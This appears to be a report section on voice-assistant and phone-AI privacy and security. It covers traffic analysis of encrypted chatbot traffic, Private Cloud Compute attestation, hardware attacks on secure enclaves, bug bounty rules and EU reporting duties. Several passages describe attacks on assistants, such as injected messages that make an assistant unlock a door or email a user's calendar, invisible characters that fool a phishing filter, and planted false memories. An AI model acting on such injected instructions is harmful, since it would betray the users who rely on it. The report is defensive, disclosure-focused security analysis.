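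The claims that survive come from three people who lived with an Alexa device that somebody else had registered. In Lasnik's view, a person who gives Alexa a command consents to the recording because the device can't work without it. Someone talking to a spouse has not made that choice, and another household member's acceptance of a policy doesn't prove consent. One plaintiff lost the part of her Washington claim about recordings made after she sued, because by then she knew about false activations and still used the device. Anyone who puts a speaker in a shared room should therefore tell everyone who uses the room, including guests.

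### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption stops someone on the network from reading a request, but it doesn't hide when the device sends data, how much it sends or which company receives it. An internet provider, or anyone who controls the home router, can compare these patterns with those recorded from known requests, a technique called traffic analysis.

Suppose a chatbot sends each word of its answer in a separate encrypted packet, and encryption adds a constant 60 bytes. Packets of 63, 62 and 67 bytes then reveal words of three, two and seven letters. A model can use the word lengths in a long answer to guess its text, though not with certainty. Padding every packet to 128 bytes would hide the word lengths, but not the number or timing of the packets.

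Wang, Kennedy and colleagues tested this kind of attack on smart speakers in 2020. Their classifier identified which of 100 voice commands someone had given an Amazon Echo with 93% accuracy, compared with 1% for random guessing. It also worked using only the traffic coming back from the server, because Alexa gave the same answers in the same voice. Disguising the traffic reduced the accuracy to 32%. The attack would probably do worse in real homes, where people make many requests outside a fixed list of 100, and against generative assistants, which vary their answers.

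Variation alone isn't enough protection. In 2025, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or described Whisper Leak, an attack on chatbots that send their answers piece by piece. They trained a classifier to recognise one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from the size and timing of the packets, and tested it on 28 language models. In a simulated mix with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic, the classifier found 5% to 20% of the target conversations for many of the models, with no false alarms. Several companies responded by adding random amounts of padding.

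The result comes from text chatbots, so it doesn't give a success rate for Siri or Alexa. A team can test its own assistant by recording encrypted traffic from repeated requests and checking whether a simple classifier can tell the requests apart. The requests should include one that the owner would want to hide, such as a question about an illness, and the team should repeat the test with padding switched on.

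### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Cloud processing usually requires users to trust the company that runs the servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute replace some of that trust with technical limits. In the first section's example, the owner asks about Maya's message and the front door, and the iPhone's software classifies the request as needing a server.

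The phone first has to prove that it is allowed to use the service, without revealing whose phone it is. Apple's original 2024 design does this with a blind signature. The phone picks a random token, disguises it and has Apple sign the disguised version. The phone then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen.

Small numbers show the trick. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. Apple signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd. The phone picks the token 5 and the disguise 2, and proceeds as follows:

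- disguised token: 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7
- Apple's signature on it: 7⁷, which leaves 28
- disguise removed: 28 / 2 = 14
- check: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5

Apple sees 7 and 28, while the server that handles the request receives 5 and 14, so the numbers don't link the request to the account. Real keys are hundreds of digits long. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple. Converge Digest lists anonymous authentication and privacy relays among the protections in Apple's 2026 expansion.

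Next, the phone must decide which servers to trust. Each server's attestation includes a hash of its software and a public encryption key, whose matching private key stays in the server's protected hardware. The phone checks the attestation's signature, then checks that the software hash is in a public log that Apple can add to but can't rewrite without detection. The log uses a tree of hashes, like the verified boot described earlier, so the phone can confirm that a release is among 1,024 in the log with ten hash calculations.

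The phone encrypts the request only after that, using keys that belong to servers it has accepted. Machines that pass the message along can't read it. If Apple secretly changed a server's software, the hash would change, and the phone would refuse to use the server unless Apple also put the new hash in the log, where outsiders could notice it.

The server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. Apple promises that the server keeps nothing afterwards, which it calls stateless computation. The original servers also discard the key to their data storage at each restart, so any leftover files become unreadable. Administrators are barred from access, and the software contains no tool for inspecting a running request, so even an engineer repairing the server cannot see one.

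Logs are a common way for private data to escape such a system, since programmers often write parts of a request into them when debugging. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a component that filters what a server may log. Apple has published the source code for this component and for the phone's side of the attestation check.

### What outsiders can verify

Researchers can run Apple's server software in a virtual environment that Apple provides, and compare published programs with the hashes in the log. This lets them look for a hidden recording feature, which they can't do with an ordinary cloud service. The inspection takes skill and time, and a log entry proves only that Apple published a hash, not that anybody examined the program. Apple's original terms also allowed up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing its software, so the log is better for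 exposing a breach afterwards than for preventing one.

Apple promised in June to publish the programs for the Google-hosted version as well, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. The announcement includes no results from an outside audit. Apple also put off releasing an updated security guide and details of the research programme until later in the year, so an assessor should check for them before relying on the newer servers.

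Attestation also depends on the security of the chips that sign it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in Intel and AMD servers. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The chips encrypted a given value at a given address the same way every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. With a stolen attestation key, they could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. They showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's protection for graphics chips.

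The attack needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD say their designs don't cover this kind of physical attack. For most cloud customers that is reasonable, but a service that claims to protect users from its own operator has to consider people who work in the data centre.

Apple's design for Google's data centres seems to address part of this problem. Apple keeps a permanent list of the hardware in the service, and for components that could leak user data, it requires attestation from chips made by at least two independent companies. Google Cloud describes its own Titan chip as one basis for trust in the machines. An attacker with only a stolen Intel key should therefore be unable to pass attestation. The protection is weaker against Google, which supplies the Titan chip and physically controls the buildings. Apple also keeps the decryption keys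 in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input, which makes a flaw in the model-serving software less useful to an attacker.

An attacker who took over a server couldn't choose whose requests it received, because nothing that reaches the system before decryption should identify the user. If the service had 10,000 servers and sent each request to one at random, a person who made 300 requests in a month would have about a 3% chance of sending at least one to the compromised server. This makes it hard to target one person, but the attacker would still see about one in every 10,000 requests across all users.

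### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features such as Magic Cue suggestions and Recorder summaries on its Pixel phones. The phone checks the server's attestation, sends an encrypted request through a relay that hides the phone's address, and receives an answer from a Gemini model running on protected Google hardware. Google says that it can't read the data and that the servers discard it when the session ends. Ordinary Gemini conversations did not automatically use Private AI Compute at launch, so a buyer can't tell from the Gemini name alone which system handles a request.

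The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google between April and September 2025. It found that timing differences at the relay might reveal which user had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. NCC Group also found three faults in the attestation software that could let an attacker disrupt the service, and Google was working on fixes when the results came out. The reviewers concluded that Google had greatly limited the risk to user data unless the company as a whole decided to expose it.

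That last condition matters more for Google than for Apple's newer servers, because Google designs the models, the main chips and the data centres. Nothing suggests that Google has abused this position. Apple uses some hardware from other companies, which would make a secret change harder to arrange but also means that more suppliers' mistakes could weaken the system. For both services, an assessor should ask for a public list of approved software hashes and test that the phone refuses a server whose hash isn't on it.

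### Where the Gemini-based Siri runs

Early statements about the new Siri seemed to conflict. Tim Cook said of Apple's deal with Google that Apple's features would continue to run on the device and in Private Cloud Compute, while Google's executives called their company Apple's preferred cloud provider. Mint's *Next-gen Siri to run on Google servers?* described the apparent conflict in February 2026.

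In June, Apple announced that some models run on the phone, some run on Apple's own servers, and the hardest requests go to Google's data centres, which also run Private Cloud Compute software. Google helped Apple build the models using Gemini technology, but Siri doesn't send requests to the ordinary Gemini service. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple's Craig Federighi said the company never stores the data.

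Federighi's statement fits the design of Private Cloud Compute, but the older Siri terms described in the first section allowed Apple to keep transcripts for up to two years. A request's privacy therefore depends on which system handles it, and a buyer should read the terms that came with iOS 27. Private processing also protects a request only while it is on the server. It doesn't protect a message that the assistant then sends to someone else, or a conversation saved on the phone.

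### Questions to ask about any assistant

Manufacturers spread information about what an assistant records and who receives it across settings screens, help pages and legal terms. Google's recording setting is in the user's Google account, not in the speaker's own settings, and the 2026 audit found that Apple also keeps Siri's setting outside the Siri page. In June, Google added another setting for images, audio and video used with certain AI features in Search (Caswell, 2026, *Google just changed a major privacy setting*). Turning off one recording setting may not cover every way a person talks to the same company's products.

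| Question | Where to look | What should prompt a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Does the audio leave the device? | Siri's settings; Amazon's notice about the March 2025 change; the maker's privacy page | "Processed securely", with no mention of where |
| How much sound from before the wake word does it send? | Alexa's help pages; the maker's support staff | No figure |
| How long does the maker keep audio and transcripts? | In the Alexa app, under Alexa Privacy and then Manage Your Alexa Data; the Google account; Apple's Siri privacy terms | "Until you delete them" as the default |
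| Does one deletion remove the audio, the transcript and every copy? | The retention policy; a written answer from the maker | An answer that mentions only recordings |
| Can people listen, and can the owner refuse? | Help pages and improvement settings | Contractors without a named role |
| Does the maker use recordings for training or advertising? | Terms of use and the privacy notice | "To improve our services", without limits |
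| Can outsiders check the server software? | Apple's security guide for Private Cloud Compute; Google's technical documents and the NCC Group review | Attestation without published software hashes |

An assessor should compare the maker's written answers with what the device does. On an iPhone, the assessor can ask Siri several harmless questions of varying difficulty, then export the report of requests sent to Private Cloud Compute and check which questions appear in it. On an Echo, the assessor can make a few requests, delete them, and check whether both the audio and the transcripts are gone. Deletion by voice doesn't work on devices running Alexa+, so the assessor has to use the app for those. Neither test can show what remains in a company's internal databases, so the buyer still needs the maker's written answer about copies.

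## Reporting and repairing flaws

Google fixed the flaw behind the notification attack on Gemini, while Apple declined three reports about its built-in models. A company's response to a report depends on what it counts as a flaw and on whether it can change a model without causing other problems.

### Why a model is harder to repair than code

A fault in ordinary code is usually in a specific place. Agyemang and colleagues say that checking the file's length before reading it would remove the whole class of fault behind the crash in Apple's hand-gesture model. When a model misreads an altered picture, there is no such line to correct, because the mistake comes from many parameters working together, and the model uses the same parameters for the pictures it reads correctly.

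The quickest repair is to block the exact input that the researcher sent, but its variants will still work. If a hostile message has five phrases and the attacker can word each one in six ways, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 versions of the same instruction, so blocking 100 leaves 7,676.

Some repairs cover a whole family of inputs. If the phone removes zero-width characters before a message reaches the filter, all versions that differ only in those characters become the same string and get the same label. This works because the cleaning step is ordinary code with an exact rule. It doesn't help when the sender rewords the message.

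Retraining can teach a model a broader pattern, but it also changes answers that nobody complained about. Suppose a message filter sorts 960 of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly before retraining and 965 afterward. It may have corrected 20 old mistakes and made 15 new ones. At 10 million such messages a day, it would missort 150,000 that it would have sorted correctly before. Overall accuracy shows only the net change, so a team has to compare the two models message by message to find the new mistakes.

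A repair's success is also measured by how much it lowers the attack's success rate. If an attack worked on 18 of 60 attempts before the repair and 3 of 60 afterwards, the repair clearly helped, but the true rate after the repair could still be anywhere from 2% to 14%. The attacker can also change the attack in response to the repair, so the earlier results are of little use for predicting next month's rate.

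### Where to make the repair

| Place | Speed once the repair is ready | Old devices | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Hours or days | Reaches every device that uses the service | Usually nothing |
| Downloaded model file | Days, as devices connect and fetch it | Reaches devices whose software can run the new file | Usually nothing, unless the maker publishes version numbers |
| Operating system | The next release, plus the time owners take to install it | Reaches only devices the maker still updates | A new version and usually release notes |

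TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* points out that the Gemini repair was on the server, so users had nothing to install. It took 89 days from report to confirmation. Apple released protections against RSAC's attack in an operating system update 160 days after the report. These intervals don't measure delivery speed, since investigation and testing probably took much of the time.

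A company that can repair a model on its servers can also change it without notice, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Developers who build on a rented model should record the date and any version name with every test, and repeat the important tests on a schedule.

Agyemang's team found that Apple seals some models into the operating system, delivers others in packages it uses to try out variants, and has devices download others when they need them. Apple could therefore replace some models without a full update. It also ships the US message filter's decision threshold in a separate small file. Without retraining the model, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would catch a promotional message that scores 0.84, but it would also catch a genuine delivery notice that scores 0.82.

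Operating system updates can't repair phones that are too old to install them. The iPhone X can't run any version of iOS later than 16, but four of six message-filter models taken from one were identical to files in iOS 26.1. If Apple corrected those files only in a new iOS release, the iPhone X would keep the faulty copies. Apple would also have to repair the Indian-English and Brazilian filters separately.

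A team may need to withdraw a bad repair quickly, but a device that correctly rejects older model files will also reject the team's previous model. The team can get around this by signing the previous model again with a new, higher version number.

### What the reward programmes accept

Large manufacturers pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Google opened a separate programme for AI products in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its own rules) and alignment issues. However, OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door among Google's own examples of a qualifying flaw. Google judges an injected prompt by its effect, paying nothing if it only changes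 what Gemini writes and up to $20,000, before any bonus, if it changes a victim's account or data.

The programme also accepts reports of stolen model parameters, leaks of sensitive data and lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which seems to cover the false memories that SafeBreach planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google counts an issue as AI-related only if interaction with a generative system is an integral part of it. SafetyCore's picture filter only sorts pictures, so an altered photograph that fools it would probably have to qualify under another Google programme.

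Microsoft's rules are the most explicit about altered inputs. Its published severity table for AI systems covers both prompt injection and adversarial examples. Microsoft rates either one Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or act on that user's behalf without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to do something first. If it only changes the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a content issue. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which includes the Copilot apps for iPhone and Android, pays $250 to $30,000. The program normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the model's hidden instructions, or types of flaw that Microsoft is already working on broadly.

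Apple's guidelines have no separate rule for model behaviour. A report must include a reliable way to reproduce an exploitable security bug that could threaten real users. The bug must affect current software in its standard configuration, which excludes the weight edits that Agyemang's team made on a jailbroken device. Apple will consider any issue with a security impact on users, even one that fits none of its published categories, and may pay $1,000 for a low-impact issue that it fixes as a precaution.

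Amazon runs a programme for reporting flaws in its devices, which covers Echo, Alexa and the cloud services behind them. It also has a private programme for its Nova models, which power Alexa and other products. CyberScoop reports that Amazon has paid more than $55,000 for 30 confirmed AI flaws through its public programme, or about $1,800 each. A researcher who finds a flaw in Alexa should ask Amazon which programme covers it and show what the assistant did, because a strange reply alone is unlikely to persuade the company.

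The table applies the published rules to findings like those in earlier sections. Each company decides case by case, so these are likely outcomes. Microsoft's column covers only flaws in its own products.

| Finding | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message makes the assistant unlock a door | Eligible | Critical or Important | Probably eligible with a working demonstration |
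| An altered recording makes the assistant email the user's calendar | Eligible | Critical or Important | Probably eligible with a working demonstration |
| Invisible characters change a message filter's label | Outside the AI programme | Content issue | Probably outside |
| A user persuades the assistant to write something forbidden | Outside | Content issue | Probably outside |
| An altered model works only on a jailbroken phone | No clear rule | No clear rule | Outside |

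### Should a missed phishing message count?

A security boundary is a limit that a system is supposed to enforce, such as the rule that one app can't read another's private data. Apple judged the hand-gesture crash by whether it crossed such a boundary.

With this test, engineers can check whether an attacker crossed the limit and whether a repair restored it. They can't repair all of a classifier's errors, because every classifier makes some and a computer can keep searching for more. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, and the programme pays the first person to report each flaw.

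Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions as in 2023, with the average submission three times as long. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) describes the same pressure at Apple, which mostly uses people to check reports. Some machine-written reports are useful, however. According to the same article, Apple credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding some of the almost 90 flaws it repaired in iOS 26.6.

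The objection to a boundary test is that it looks at what an attacker's software can reach, whereas many attacks on models work by misleading a person. Agyemang and colleagues call the built-in models a security boundary in their own right, because the models take in strangers' content and other parts of the system trust their answers. A strict test also discourages researchers from reporting flaws, such as the phishing result that the team never sent to Apple. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI flaws often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

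It is hard to decide whether the phishing result is a vulnerability. A victim may lose more money to a phishing text that Apple's filter labelled transactional than to a crashing app. But nobody gained access to anything, and calling the wrong label a vulnerability would imply that Apple had guaranteed correct labels, which it never did.

Suppose a company sells a filter as protection against fraud. It stops 95% of phishing texts, so 5,000 out of 100,000 get through. If one recipient in 1,000 loses money, there are five victims. Someone then finds a way to disguise any message so that the filter stops only 35% of them. Now 65,000 texts get through, and there are 65 victims. It would be absurd to treat each of the original 5,000 misses as a security flaw, but the disguise does more harm than many flaws that cross a security boundary. The company would have good reason to accept a report of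 the disguise and to have users report single missed messages through an ordinary feedback button.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a feature and needs protection against misuse at scale. A disguise that works on most messages fits the description of an abuse risk well. Invisible characters in texts to an iPhone may also come close, although the published test was small.

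Replacing a yes-or-no decision with a severity scale might also help. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) that security teams use to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft it. A missed phishing text isn't a jailbreak, so the scale as proposed would not settle this dispute.

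### EU duties for phones, speakers and assistants

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to connected devices and to software, including commercial apps. A company that publishes its own app in the EU is therefore a manufacturer under the Act, even if it makes no hardware. The Act also covers cloud processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs in order to work.

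Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. These duties also cover products that were on sale before the Act.

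The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broader than a crossed security boundary. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Good-faith research doesn't trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline, so SafeBreach's report would not have triggered it by itself, but a stranger's text that opened someone's front door would. A phishing text that gets past a filter is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the sender has exploited the filter or merely benefited from its mistake. A manufacturer should decide how to treat such cases before one occurs, since 24 hours leaves little time to debate them.

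The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then:

- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- provide free security updates, normally for at least five years
- publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws
- keep a list of the software components in each product
- pass on any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it, which would include a flaw in a bought or open model

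Prompt injection is a known weakness of every assistant that reads strangers' text, so the first of these duties could be hard to meet. Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. If a manufacturer's software never lets received text operate a lock, the manufacturer has a strong case that prompt injection can't be used to open it. A manufacturer that relies on a classifier to block such attacks has to argue that they succeed too rarely to meet the definition.

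The Act lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products, along with smart door locks and operating systems. A maker of a product in this class can assess it only if the maker follows recognised standards or an approved certification scheme. Otherwise an outside body must do the assessment. A phone isn't in this class merely because it contains an assistant. The fine for breaking the main duties or the reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

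A 2025 implementing regulation describes these product categories in more detail and includes smart speakers with a built-in assistant. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. Manufacturers should check the current consolidated text of the Act before they build a reporting process around the original.

Since 1 August 2025, a year later than first planned, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 has required internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones and wireless speakers, to avoid harming networks. Products that handle personal data must protect it, and those that can transfer money must have safeguards against fraud. The rules don't mention machine-learning models, but an assistant that makes payments on a stranger's spoken command would have difficulty meeting the fraud requirement. The Commission may withdraw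 or narrow these rules to avoid overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act, whose text mentions that possibility.

Under the UK's shorter rules, makers of consumer connected products, including phones and smart speakers, have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for security reports and say how long security updates will last since 29 April 2024. The law doesn't set a minimum period for updates. The United States has no general federal law of this kind for consumer devices. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did over children's Alexa recordings, and California has required reasonable security features in connected devices since 2020. The Cyber Trust Mark, a federal label for secure smart-home products, is voluntary.

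### Handling a report

A small team can follow the same steps as a large manufacturer.

1. Record the product version, language, settings, time and account, together with the model's hash if the model is on the device. For a model on a server, keep the conversation's identifier too, which Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to supply.
2. Run the reporter's input at least 20 times on the current version. An attack that works once in 20 attempts is still a flaw if the attacker can send 20 messages.
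3. In a test build, replace the model's answer with the worst one it could give, and see what the product does. If the door opens, the product lacks a rule outside the model, and adding that rule matters more than retraining.
4. Work out who could be harmed and whether the victim has to do anything. Search the logs for signs that somebody has already used the flaw, because evidence of real attacks may start the EU's 24-hour deadline.
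5. Limit the harm while the repair is in progress, for example by switching off the affected action on the server. Tell the reporter what has changed and agree when they can publish. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* ask researchers to withhold detailed exploit code for 30 days after a repair. For a model that may be too short, since readers can use a blocked input as the starting point for a variant.
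6. Before repairing anything, ask someone who won't work on the repair to write about 200 variants of the attack. Give half to the people making the repair and keep the other half back.
7. Make the repair and compare the old and new versions on ordinary inputs, one answer at a time. Include every language, the compressed model that ships and the oldest device the team supports.
8. Test the repaired product with the 100 variants that the repairers have never seen, and invite the reporter to try new ones. If none works, the true success rate for variants of that kind could still be almost 4%, so any action that needs a lower rate should have a fixed rule in front of it. Keep the variants and run them again whenever the model changes, because later retraining can undo the repair.
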